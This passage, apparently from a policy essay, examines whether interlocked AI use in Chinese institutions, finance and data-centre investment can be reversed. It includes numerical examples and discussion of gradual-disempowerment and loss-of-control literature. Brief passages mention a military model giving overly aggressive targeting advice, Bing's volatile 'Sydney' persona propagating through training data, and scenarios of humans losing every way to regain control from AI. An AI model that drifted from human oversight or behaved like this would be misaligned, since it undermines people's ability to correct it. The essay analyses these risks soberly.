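| Banks | Over 30,000 assisted loan approvals a day at one bank, and 15.56 million hours replaced in a year at another | Use, as the banks estimate it |
| Schools and universities | Courses, and national plans for 2030 | Intentions |
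| Military | Dozens of procurement documents naming DeepSeek in about six months | Attempts to buy |

The military count is tiny beside the roughly 25,000 notices that the army's procurement platform posts every day, which would come to more than four million in six months. However, secret purchases would not appear on the platform, and earlier AI buying was larger. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024.

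Cheung and Lau also found doubts inside the military. Researchers at an artillery academy wrote that R1 was too large for small autonomous platforms, while the more compact V3 sometimes gave dangerous tactical advice, such as overly aggressive target choices. In policing, most applications were still pilots, and officers mainly used DeepSeek for basic tasks such as drafting documents.

### Where the domains are connected

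The strongest link is between *public data and bank lending*, and it closely resembles the earlier example of a ministry whose records banks use to approve loans. A national credit platform lets banks look up, with authorisation, 74 categories of information about companies, including tax payments, business registration and social security contributions. According to a 2025 China Daily report, banks had lent 37.3 trillion yuan (US$5.13 trillion) through the platform. In July 2026 the central bank and eight other agencies set out to share more data on technology companies (Li, 2026, *China broadens data sharing to channel more funding to tech companies*).

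Data connects the banks to the government here, and AI matters mainly on the banks' side. If tax offices stopped using AI but sent the same records, lenders would probably notice little difference. If the banks gave up AI, the government's data would probably be less useful, because loan officers could not study 74 categories of information about every small firm that applied. The link between AI in government and AI in banks would be much stronger if agencies sent banks AI-generated ratings of companies instead of records. Data sharing is also incomplete. A week after the July announcement, Jiang (2026), in *Tech finance data to play bigger role in banking*, reported a commentary complaining that China still had no unified data platform and that departments and regions did not share enough data.

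The link between *education and hiring* is still mostly planned. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), issued in April with four other agencies, tells vocational schools to design training together with companies. It also calls for a national data platform to match the supply of graduates to demand, and efforts to make AI a foundation course at universities. Times Higher Education's *China aims for 'agile' education with fast-track degree approvals* reports that universities can now open a new degree programme in the same year they propose it.

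If these plans work, students will gain more from AI courses when employers use AI, and employers will gain more from AI when recruits know how to use it. This *institutional complementarity* would be deliberate. But a student who began a four-year degree in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2030, so neither side can have adapted much to the other yet.

It is harder to predict whether schools will also stop teaching students to work without AI. The action plan promotes AI study companions, automatic grading and AI help with lesson preparation, but education ministry guidelines issued in May 2025 barred primary-school pupils from using open-ended content generators by themselves. China teaches young children about AI while restricting some of the uses that New York has stopped.

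Shared computing connects many users, mostly because they depend on the same systems. County governments should in principle use the models and computing power of the government above them rather than build their own. The education plan would connect universities, companies and national computing centres over one network. Sharing a centre's fixed costs also creates a modest link between its users. If a centre costs 120 million yuan a year to run, four equal users pay 30 million each. If one leaves, the other three pay 40 million each unless the centre finds a new customer, but they can still do their work.

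Civil and military suppliers also overlap. Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that sells computers built around Huawei's chips, has won one of the largest DeepSeek-related military contracts and has large contracts with state-owned finance firms. If the army stopped buying from it, the finance firms could carry on as before. The army and the finance firms are adopting AI in parallel from the same supplier, and the same is true of most DeepSeek use in government and banking.

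Universities are more closely connected to the military through chips. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington research group, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American-designed AI chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. They used their academic status to justify the imports and obscured their ties to military and intelligence bodies. Civilian universities are valuable to the army here because foreign suppliers treat them differently. However, the known purchases were worth only about US$1.7 million, and the link would exist even if no university used AI to teach.

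### What open weights change

Open weights make both the supplier and the system easier to remove. Anthropic could have ended its military contract and withdrawn Claude, but DeepSeek cannot withdraw R1 from a bank that has installed it on its own machines, because the bank has a copy and can run it without the company. The bank can also replace the model. ICBC's system, for example, includes more than ten leading models, so the bank has alternatives if one falls behind.

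Interchangeable models make it easier to replace one model with another, but they do much less to help an institution stop using AI. If China Merchants Bank moves staff to other jobs because AI has replaced 15.56 million hours of their work, switching from DeepSeek to Qwen would leave that work with AI. To take the work back from AI, the bank would have to find about 8,000 people to do it. Easy switching also gives the bank less reason to worry about dependence, and so less reason to keep those people available.

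Open weights also shift some of the dependence to hardware. A bank that can choose any model may still have only one kind of chip to run it on. Established companies well connected to state buyers sold most of the all-in-one machines. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, also note that government support has mattered a great deal to open-weight development in China and may not continue. If that support stopped, users would keep the models they had, but those models would gradually fall behind.

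Open weights make it harder for a government to end a use of AI. It would have to get every institution that held a copy of the model to stop running it, rather than order one supplier to switch off a service. A copy on an office computer is also easy to hide.

China's financial regulator has begun to require banks and insurers to have a fallback for their AI models. *国家金融监督管理总局发布 《关于银行业保险业人工智能安全开发应用的指导意见》* (Backer 2026) reproduces the June 2026 rules in full. Firms must provide either a backup system or a manual process, and must set conditions for stopping a model in an emergency and for retiring it. A firm's risk committee must approve high-risk uses of generative AI, such as credit approval and insurance claims. If a model's results in a high-risk use cannot be explained well enough, a person must make the final decision.

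These protections are stronger than any the Pentagon is known to have had when it set out to remove Claude. However, because banks can choose between a backup system and a manual process, a bank could presumably comply by keeping a second AI model ready. That would protect it if the first model failed but would not help it work without AI. Shenzhen's city government addressed this better in 2025, when it promised to keep a human team available around the clock alongside its DeepSeek service.

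### Can the state reverse course?

China's leaders have ended whole lines of business at short notice, which few other governments could do. In July 2021 they barred companies from making a profit by tutoring children in core school subjects, and banned such lessons at weekends and in school holidays. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, later said that it had dismissed 60,000 people. Five weeks after the tutoring rules, the games regulator limited under-18s to one hour of online play a day, and only on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays.

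The tutoring ban also shows the limits of that power. Children still had to sit the same competitive university entrance exam, so many parents hired tutors illegally, often at higher prices. The state also had authority over the exam, but left it in place, which kept up demand for tutoring. A ban on AI in loan reviews could fail in the same way if banks still had to process as many loans with as few staff. They would have reason to keep using AI quietly, and with open-weight models they could do so without a supplier's help.

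Policy towards technology companies has also changed direction. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the years from 2017 to early 2020 China's "Go-Go Era" for AI, when investment was heavy and regulation minimal. The state then cracked down on the large technology companies before courting them again from 2023. Sheehan thinks these reversals reduced investors' trust. Investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about US$25 billion in 2021 to US$8.6 billion in 2024, though Covid lockdowns and a weak economy also contributed. If a state often reverses course, fewer people may follow its next plan, including a plan to replace AI.

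China's current plans mostly concern how to use AI safely. AI Plus called for work on legislation. The planning agency promotes adoption by coordinating AI Plus, but it also helped write the 2025 guidelines that confine AI to a supporting role in government. Concern about jobs might give the agency a reason to change its priorities. AI Plus includes a sentence about reducing the effects on employment, and Sheehan heard rumours that, after taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against driverless cars, the agency had commissioned a major study of those effects.

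If China's leadership decided to remove AI from some task, it could coordinate the change more easily than the United States could, because one order could reach the banks, schools, ministries and army. If AI stays, it is therefore more likely to be because the leadership prefers it, even if the public would choose otherwise.

The leadership would also need to know what depended on AI before ordering its removal, but it has poor information. The officials who told Beijing that they had fully deployed DeepSeek would also report on its removal, and they would again have reason to say what the leadership wanted to hear.

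## The financial system's dependence on AI suppliers and AI investment

China's financial regulator requires banks and insurers to have a fallback for their AI models. Supervisors elsewhere also worry about financial firms' use of AI, and increasingly about investment in it. A firm can be exposed to one of these risks without the other. A bank may have to stop approving loans for a day if its AI supplier has an outage, while a pension fund that uses no AI can still lose heavily if demand for AI falls, because it may own bonds that paid for data centres.

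### What financial firms use AI for

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, found in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that banks use AI for credit risk, fraud detection and document handling, but are more cautious about using it for core decisions. Insurers use it to handle claims and underwrite policies.

One of its case studies describes an insurer that receives about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary assessment of a client. Underwriters used to take one to three working days to answer. AI now drafts an assessment in about 45 seconds, and an underwriter reviews it. If each request took two hours by hand, the insurer would need about 50 full-time staff to go back to the old method, which would be inconvenient for a large insurer but not a crisis.

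Britain has the most useful series of figures, from surveys that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) carry out every two years. The 2022 and 2024 figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and *BoE/FCA*, a summary by the law firm CMS. For 2026, the adoption figure comes from Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026), and the supplier figures come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026).

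| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| AI from outside suppliers | – | A third of all uses | 53% of the systems firms consider most important |
| Three largest suppliers' share of reported cloud relationships | – | 73% | 79%, including computing power |

The rows on suppliers use slightly different measures in the two years, so they are weak evidence of a trend. Only about 100 firms completed the whole 2026 survey, and they reported on themselves. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a government survey from early 2025 which found that just 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. The plan also notes that larger firms adopt AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones.

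Most firms limit what AI can do on its own. In the 2026 survey, 80% had deployed AI agents but only 2% had given them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within a year. If these firms had to give up AI now, they would mostly lose help with work that people still supervise.

### How concentrated the suppliers are

The Financial Stability Board (2025) suggested that authorities judge reliance on AI suppliers by criticality (how much damage a failure would do), concentration (how many firms use the same supplier) and substitutability (how easily firms could switch suppliers). British firms' answers raise concerns about concentration and suggest that firms know little about the AI they have bought. Only 24% reported a deep understanding of their suppliers' systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances.

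techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, argues that sovereignty rests on control and choice, according to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. That is a sensible standard, but a bank that doesn't understand a system has limited control over it.

Concentration also makes switching suppliers harder than it looks to any one firm. Suppose three equal suppliers account for 79 of every 100 relationships, or about 26 each. If one fails and all its customers move to the other two, each remaining supplier has to take on about 13 more, increasing its workload by half, possibly overnight. Even if every customer has a sound plan to switch, the plans could all fail at once because the remaining suppliers may not have enough capacity.

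### What supervisors have done

Britain now regulates some of the suppliers directly. The Treasury can designate a company as a Critical Third Party if its failure could harm many financial firms at once. The first four were the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November 2026 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority jointly oversee the services these companies provide to the financial sector, but not the rest of their business.

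None of the nine is a specialist developer of AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The regime covers AI mainly through the cloud companies that host many models, so a bank could depend heavily on a model whose developer is outside the regime.

Banks remain responsible for their own suppliers despite the designations. British supervisors expect banks to have and test exit plans for important outsourced services. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, puts similar duties on financial firms and lets European authorities oversee critical technology suppliers. The authorities named 19 of these suppliers in November 2025.

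An exit plan usually describes how to move a service to another supplier or bring it in-house. Like the backup systems that Chinese rules allow, such a plan may not help a bank operate without AI.

Some changes are hard to undo even with the same supplier. The Financial Stability Board warns that a new version of a model can make an AI system perform worse, and that returning to the earlier state can be difficult or impossible. Form3, which processes payments, runs its services on several companies' clouds at once to avoid relying on one. This is expensive, but it would protect Form3 if a supplier failed, without anyone having to carry out a plan during the outage.

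### When a shared supplier becomes a complementarity

Most of this dependence is *common dependence*, since a bank that rents computing power from Amazon loses nothing when another bank stops renting it. Supervisors can reduce the danger with more suppliers, better testing and spare capacity, without asking anyone to give up AI.

Criminals choose their targets, so one bank's fraud detection affects other banks. Suppose ten similar banks all use AI to catch fraud, and criminals attempt $100 million of fraud a year, $10 million against each bank. If one bank stops using AI, criminals might attempt $40 million there, leaving less than $7 million for each of the others. AI detection is therefore worth more to a bank when its rivals have it, which fits the definition of complementarity. But unlike the banks that relied on the ministry's instant confirmations, the other nine gain when one bank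 stops, so the *removal cost* for the whole group is smaller than the loss to that bank.

If the ten banks agreed to give up AI together, fraud would spread evenly among them again, but criminals would keep using AI, for example to fake faces and documents. A *coordinated change* works only if everyone whose choices matter takes part. AI fraud detection is therefore probably among the hardest uses to end, and few people would want to end it.

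Competition can create a similar link. When one insurer returns an assessment in 45 seconds, sales agents may stop waiting three days for another insurer's. Each insurer has more reason to use AI because its rivals do. If all insurers slowed down together, none would lose business to the others, but customers would wait longer.

Supervision could link finance and public administration in their use of AI. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) covers regulators' own use of AI. If supervisors use AI to read firms' records, they can request far more of them, and firms may need AI to produce the extra records. A bank could then return to manual reporting only if its supervisor asked for less.

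### The money behind data centres

Investors have spent so much on AI that a fall in its use could hurt people who don't use it. *All chips in!*, a 2025 Bank of England staff article, estimated that AI-related companies made up roughly 44% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. That figure includes chip makers, cloud companies and firms that cool data centres, as well as model developers.

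Companies first paid for much of their AI infrastructure from profits, but they are borrowing more. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) cited estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. That would be about $500 billion a year from lenders and investors.

By November 2026, the Bank of England expected hyperscalers, the large technology companies that run vast data centres, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year, more than double the 2025 total. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that this was about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. When chip makers and data-centre operators are included, the sector's borrowing exceeds that of some large governments, including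 Britain's.

The Bank also estimated that hyperscalers' debts and commitments now exceed $4 trillion. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), the total includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities as well as debt. It is not a forecast of losses, since a company that has promised to buy chips will receive the chips, and one that has leased a building may be able to sublet it.

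The spending also supports economic growth, but its contribution depends on the change in investment, not the level. In a $30 trillion economy, a rise in AI investment from $500 billion to $600 billion adds about a third of a percentage point to growth that year. If investment then stays at $600 billion, it adds nothing, and if it falls to $300 billion, it subtracts a full point. Imported chips shrink these effects because the money goes to producers abroad. A government restriction on AI could therefore slow growth even if it only stopped investment from rising.

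### One data centre, and who would lose

Many hyperscalers keep data centres off their balance sheets. A separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, owns the building and borrows against the rent. The hyperscaler may support the loan with a lease, a promise to buy or a guarantee. The Bank of England says these arrangements make it hard to tell whether borrowers could meet their future obligations.

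Suppose such a company builds a data centre for $10 billion and leases it to an AI developer. Its owners put in $2 billion, and private lenders and bond buyers provide $8 billion at 6% interest. The company uses the rent to repay the debt in 15 equal yearly payments of about $824 million. Life insurers and pension funds like such debt because they have to pay pensions for decades and want income that lasts.

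After five years, governments restrict AI so sharply that the developer no longer needs the building and ends its lease. The company still owes $6.06 billion. The building, its cooling and its power connection are still useful for other computing, but the chips are old and many data centres are for sale at once, so a buyer pays only $3 billion, leaving a shortfall of about $3.06 billion.

| | If a hyperscaler guaranteed the debt | If nobody guaranteed it |
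|---|---|---|
| Owners of the company | Lose what remains of their $2 billion | Lose what remains of their $2 billion |
| Lenders and bondholders | Lose nothing | Lose $3.06 billion |
| Hyperscaler | Pays $3.06 billion | Pays nothing |

Without the guarantee, an insurer that had provided 5% of the debt would lose about $153 million. If it had $8 billion of capital to absorb losses, it would lose less than 2% of that capital. But the same restriction would affect every data centre. If the insurer held $5 billion of similar debt and lost the same proportion of it, it would lose about $2.5 billion, almost a third of its capital. In a pension fund without an employer's guarantee, the loss would reduce members' savings.

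The electricity supplier could also lose money. Suppose it built a $1.5 billion power station for the data centre and planned to recover the cost evenly over 30 years. If the data centre stopped buying power after five years, the supplier would still have $1.25 billion to recover. Charging that to a million other customers would cost each of them $50 a year for 25 years, before interest. A contract with minimum payments would make the developer cover this cost for as long as the contract lasted, provided the developer could still pay. Most of the loss would disappear if the power station could replace an older one or serve new factories.

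Adding these losses to the fall in share prices would count some of the money twice, since a hyperscaler's shares fall partly because shareholders expect it to pay on its guarantees. The $10 billion is a *sunk investment*, so society's loss is the useful work the data centre would have done. The contracts determine which investors and customers bear the financial loss.

One user giving up AI would barely affect this chain. If a ministry stopped using AI to check incomes, the data centre would rent its computers to someone else. The investment tie therefore does little to explain why a particular bank or school keeps AI, but it matters for restrictions that apply to many users at once. Linked users can avoid losing their partners if they all change together, but that kind of coordinated change would also leave data centres empty.

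Announcing a restriction years before it takes effect reduces the conflict. If the government in this example announced the restriction in year five but let the data centre operate until year ten, the company would owe $3.47 billion when the lease ended. If the site still sold for $3 billion, the shortfall would be $0.47 billion instead of $3.06 billion. Lenders would also have five years to stop financing new data centres.

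### Would the losses spread?

Official tests have covered this only indirectly. The BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* reports that in December 2025 the large British banks passed a test in which the economy shrank by 5% and unemployment doubled. The Bank of England then announced plans to lower the capital that banks must hold. The test modelled a general recession rather than a collapse in AI, and it covered banks, although insurers, pension funds and private lenders may hold much of the data-centre debt. A separate exercise includes managers of private funds, and the Bank of England (2026) said in July that it was helping to fill gaps in the data on private credit.

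In November 2026, companies on the Nasdaq, an American stock exchange with many technology firms, lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week before prices partly recovered. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that the effects on other markets were limited, but warned that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for instance, a chip maker invests in a developer that uses the money to buy its chips. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer.

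The Bank worries most that investors who have borrowed to buy shares may have to sell other assets, including government bonds, to cover their losses. November's fall caused little of this forced selling, which is reassuring about a short shock but less reassuring about a lasting loss of demand.

Both dependencies could also harm banks at the same time. If lenders stopped financing AI, a financially weak supplier might close, and banks that used its models would lose the service just as their AI investments fell in value. Supervisors who check a bank's software suppliers separately from its loans could miss this combined risk.

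### Are governments now unwilling to restrict AI?

Some evidence supports the view that governments cannot restrict AI without doing too much economic damage, because so much growth and so many savings now depend on it. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said in November 2026 that AI investment was helping the British economy hold up better than expected, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). A minister who proposed a broad restriction would face objections from people worried about their pensions and electricity bills as well as from technology companies.

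British policy favours AI adoption. In January 2026 the government asked regulators for a plan to help enable safe AI innovation, and for yearly reports on how their work supports it (A&O Shearman, *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services*, 2026). In April the Treasury agreed, in a reply to a parliamentary committee, that safe adoption offered significant opportunities (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). But governments would have these reasons to promote AI even if nobody had borrowed to build a data centre. The government's requests and statements are therefore evidence that ministers want AI, but only weak evidence that investors' losses would stop them from restricting it.

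Governments have also acted against AI companies. The US government blacklisted Anthropic even though the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue. Rival companies took over the work, so investors in the sector as a whole had less to fear. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how a government would treat a restriction that hit all suppliers.

Past investment busts suggest that economies can absorb large losses. The Nasdaq index fell by almost 80% between 2000 and 2002, and many telecommunications companies went bankrupt. Other companies bought their fibre-optic cables cheaply and used them for years. The American recession of 2001 lasted only eight months. The financial crisis of 2008 did far more damage because heavily indebted banks held much of the bad debt. This comparison suggests that the danger from AI investment depends less on how much investors have spent than on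 who lent the money and how much those lenders had borrowed themselves.

The analogy with fibre is imperfect. Demand for internet traffic grew after the bust, so the cables were used, whereas a broad ban on AI would remove the demand. Chips also lose their value much faster than cables. But a ban on one use, such as automated lending decisions, would leave nearly all data centres with other customers, and investors would hardly notice. The argument that investment makes it hard for governments to restrict AI is therefore plausible for a sudden, general cut in AI use but weak for most of the restrictions anyone has proposed.

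Governments also have financial reasons to accept less AI investment. The Bank thinks that AI borrowing may be raising interest rates around the world, which would make governments' own debts more expensive. Bailey also named a loss of public trust as a risk to AI investment, so rules that prevented a serious accident could protect investors' money. Policy also partly determines how much the financial system depends on AI investment, since regulators can limit how much data-centre debt an insurer holds and require developers to sign long electricity contracts before a utility builds for them.

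## Arguments that interlocked AI becomes irreversible

A government that feared investors' losses could still restrict AI if it accepted those losses. Some writers go further and argue that as AI spreads through linked institutions, people could lose the power to remove it, whatever losses they were willing to accept. In the four-domain example, the domains keep using AI only because none wants to stop first, and four conditional promises are enough to let them all stop. Anyone who argues that AI becomes irreversible has to explain why nobody could make or keep those promises.

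### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well mainly because these systems need people's work and cooperation. People also steer the systems deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting. The systems' dependence on people is easy to overlook because every society has had it. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, the systems will no longer need people and may drift from what people want, even if every AI does exactly what its users ask.

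Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend. Competition pushes firms to hand tasks, and then decisions, to AI, because a firm that requires human review is slower than its rivals. Workers and employers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which speeds up the replacement.

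People could lose influence this way while getting richer. Suppose an economy grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, while the share directed by people's spending falls from 70% to 14%. People then spend 140, twice as much as before, but 86% of production serves other purposes, up from 30%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot meet their basic needs. Losing wages would not be enough to cause either outcome, because people could still get income by owning shares in AI companies or taxing them. They would need the state to protect their property or collect the tax, so much of the argument depends on what happens to the state.

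*Culture* has depended on people to create ideas, pass them on and believe them. A belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with their community, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly read what circulates, an idea could spread without benefiting anyone. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example, "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

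*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports sudden and lasting drops in diversity in data on how people used GPT models after OpenAI released new versions. This fits a loop in which people and models repeat each other's ideas. But the drops may also have occurred because new versions attracted different users or tasks, and chatbot conversations are only a small part of a culture.

The *state* has needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments had reason to educate people whose work they taxed, and police and troops could refuse an order. If taxes on AI profits replaced taxes on wages, and machines did much of the policing and fighting, governments would lose both reasons to listen to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens. The comparison is useful, but Norway remained a democracy after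 it found oil, so the effect probably depends a good deal on a country's existing institutions.

### Why the three might fail to correct one another

One might expect each system to restrain the others, as when a state regulates its markets. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same channels can carry harm. Tobacco companies used their money for decades to influence both governments and public attitudes. They also argue that using one system to repair another can leave people more dependent on the system doing the repair:

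| What people might try | What it would protect | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| The state shares out AI profits | Incomes | The state gains leverage over citizens who live on its payments |
| The state regulates AI-made media | Culture | The state gains power over what people read and see |
| Citizens get more direct control of government | The state | Manipulated opinion turns into policy more easily |

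These are real risks, but the table does not show how large they are. Pensioners in many countries already live on state payments, yet vote in large numbers. The danger is greater if the state no longer needs anyone's taxes or labour, and no country has yet been in that position.

Kulveit and colleagues also point out that similar incentives separately push companies, governments and individuals towards AI. This makes their forecast less dependent on *institutional complementarity*, since all three systems could weaken without any links between them, as the German sectors may have done. It also makes the problem harder to solve by agreement, because if each party wants AI whatever the others do, a *coordinated change* falls apart once one of them sees a chance to return to AI.

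Links between institutions can spread reform as well as decline, as Amable argued about Germany. Kulveit and colleagues expect decline because influence follows wealth and power, which they think will move towards whoever relies most on AI. An Australian court was able to end Robodebt's income averaging partly because the court's own work did not depend on it. A court that used the same AI as the ministry to read evidence might find it harder to see the ministry's mistakes.

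### Legal authority without practical ability

Kulveit and colleagues argue that oversight boards and elections could survive all this and still lose control, because officials might need more AI to understand what the first AI had decided. Officials could also lose control to ordinary technology if too few of them can still do the work by hand. Suppose a ministry makes two million income checks a year, each taking an hour by hand. At 1,600 working hours a year per official, it would need 1,250 officials to do them all. If only 442 still know how, the number left after twenty years in the earlier example of retirement without training, they could do about 35% of the work.

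The minister could lawfully and quickly order the AI system off, but the ministry would then have to delay most payments, make them unchecked, or turn the system back on. Making unchecked payments for a few months might be tolerable, so the minister still has a choice. But the options are much worse than the minister's legal power implies, and they get worse every year that the ministry trains nobody to do the system's work.

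Kim, Lee and colleagues focus on this kind of dependence in *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They define AI lock-in as excessive reliance that erodes people's skills and ability to function independently, and leaves them vulnerable if AI becomes unavailable. They think it is already under way for individuals, societies and nations, and that a service failure or a geopolitical conflict could make it much worse. They argue largely from scenarios, and the skill studies described earlier were too short to show whether such losses are permanent.

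*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) adds a reason why such dependence would grow. As systems improve, the economic and strategic benefits of using them in high-stakes settings increase, so people give them wider permissions. Vulnerability therefore grows along with the benefits, and removing the system means giving up more each year.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three steps: people transfer important decisions to AI, they lose meaningful control, and they lose every realistic way of regaining it. Each step needs its own evidence. Delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, an alternative to switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The paper also lists human dependence among the reasons an off switch may not be enough. There is plenty of evidence for the first step and some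 for the second, but the third is still a prediction.

### A model of delegation and checking

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* gives a more precise account of how individually sensible choices could produce such an outcome. Two people each decide whether to check AI output carefully or accept it. Suppose each gets 4 points if both check and 2 if both accept. If only one checks, that person gets 1 and the other gets 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each does better by accepting, whether or not the other checks, yet both then end up with 2 instead of 4.

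The prisoner's dilemma needs different remedies from the four-domain example. Once all four domains have left AI, none wants to return, so their agreement holds without enforcement. In the prisoner's dilemma, each person gains by breaking an agreement to check, so the agreement needs monitoring and penalties. Under the model's remedies, small groups can talk and develop shared norms, while large organisations can impose audits and rules about disclosing AI use.

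The model also gives an equation for what one user gets from a way of working, called path A:

U_A(n_A) = P_A(n_A) / C_A + r · n_A

The user's payoff is the quality of the results (P_A) divided by the effort they take (C_A), plus a gain r for each of the n_A people who work the same way. If path A is delegation, effort is low, so the payoff is high at first, but past some threshold accumulated errors lower the quality.

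An invented example shows how this can trap people. There are 100 users, and r is 0.05. Delegated work has a quality of 8 and takes 1 unit of effort, but each person who delegates beyond the first 40 lowers its quality by 0.1. Checked work has a quality of 12 but takes 3 units of effort, so it is worth 4 before the gain from other users.

| People who delegate | Quality of delegated work | Each person who delegates gets | Each person who checks gets |
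|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 9 |
| 40 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| 70 | 5 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 7 | – |

Once more than about ten people delegate, the rest gain by joining them. Everyone then gets a payoff of 7, down from 9 when everyone checked. A person who goes back to checking alone gets about 4, so nobody does. If r were 0.02 or less, that person would do better by going back, and people would not be stuck delegating.

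With these numbers, an agreement to return to checking would last, because a lone delegator would get about 8 instead of 9. The equation therefore does not always produce a prisoner's dilemma. Such a dilemma is more likely if delegators' errors also harm those who check, for instance by entering records that everybody uses. The model includes no data on r or the threshold, so it shows that lock-in is possible but not how common it is. It also allows for two better outcomes, in which a stubborn minority keeps checking or institutions enforce high standards.

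### The critics of gradual scenarios

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios are vague about how societies react. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but, on this reading, none that slows the process. People appear as onlookers in their account, although technological change has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the textile workers who broke machines in England in 1811–12 to the Hollywood writers who struck partly over AI in 2023. Countries also differ, so a single worldwide slide is unlikely. Jedlička expects many branching paths and thinks that fear of advanced AI could change its course before it arrives.

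The charge about feedback is too strong, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss how systems restrain one another and argue that the restraint may fail. They could also turn some of Jedlička's own concessions to their advantage:

- Resistance is not the same as reversal. Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of the early machine-breakers was often short-lived.
- AI creates defenders as well as opponents. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on the technology.
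- A failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and the gradual story could hold for a long time before any unrest interrupts it.

Differences between countries are a more serious problem for the claim that interlocked AI becomes irreversible. Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, note that after the Black Death made labour scarce, workers in western Europe gained power while serfdom grew stronger in the east. They expect AI to make countries' institutions diverge in a similar way. If so, some countries could keep skills and institutions that others had lost, and help those countries restore them.

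Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this. They argue that a country may become weaker than its rivals if it gives up the benefits of AI to protect its citizens' influence, so the most powerful states could be those whose citizens have the least influence. Nagar and Eaves also expect countries to diverge most when AI advances quickly in a few rich ones. Countries without it would then be poorly placed to restrain the leaders. The critics have not shown that gradual disempowerment would be easy to reverse, only that it is not inevitable, and its proponents do not claim that it is.

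### AI makes software cheaper to replace

AI also weakens lock-in by making software much cheaper to rewrite. In 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting a product from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company could make (Engineer's Codex, 2026, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*). In 2026 Shopify, X, Discord and GitHub were all rewriting large programs or had just finished.

The best documented case is Bun, a tool that runs programs written in JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes how Anthropic's Claude translated 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into another, Rust, in 11 days. He estimated that a small team would have needed a full year. Up to 64 copies of Claude wrote code at once, and two more reviewed each piece, with instructions to look for reasons it would fail. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns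 Bun, so he has an interest in presenting the work favorably. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found signs of the Rust version in an ordinary copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun.

GitHub's rewrite was bigger and slower. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, describes moving the software behind GitHub's AI coding agent to 800,000 lines of Rust. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the move took about 14.5 weeks, during which GitHub kept releasing updates. Headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI use, which Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, treats as partly hype. People also reviewed the new code, according to InfoQ, and GitHub added it in 128 separate sets of changes. Even so, the AI bill is about what one experienced American programmer earns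 in a year.

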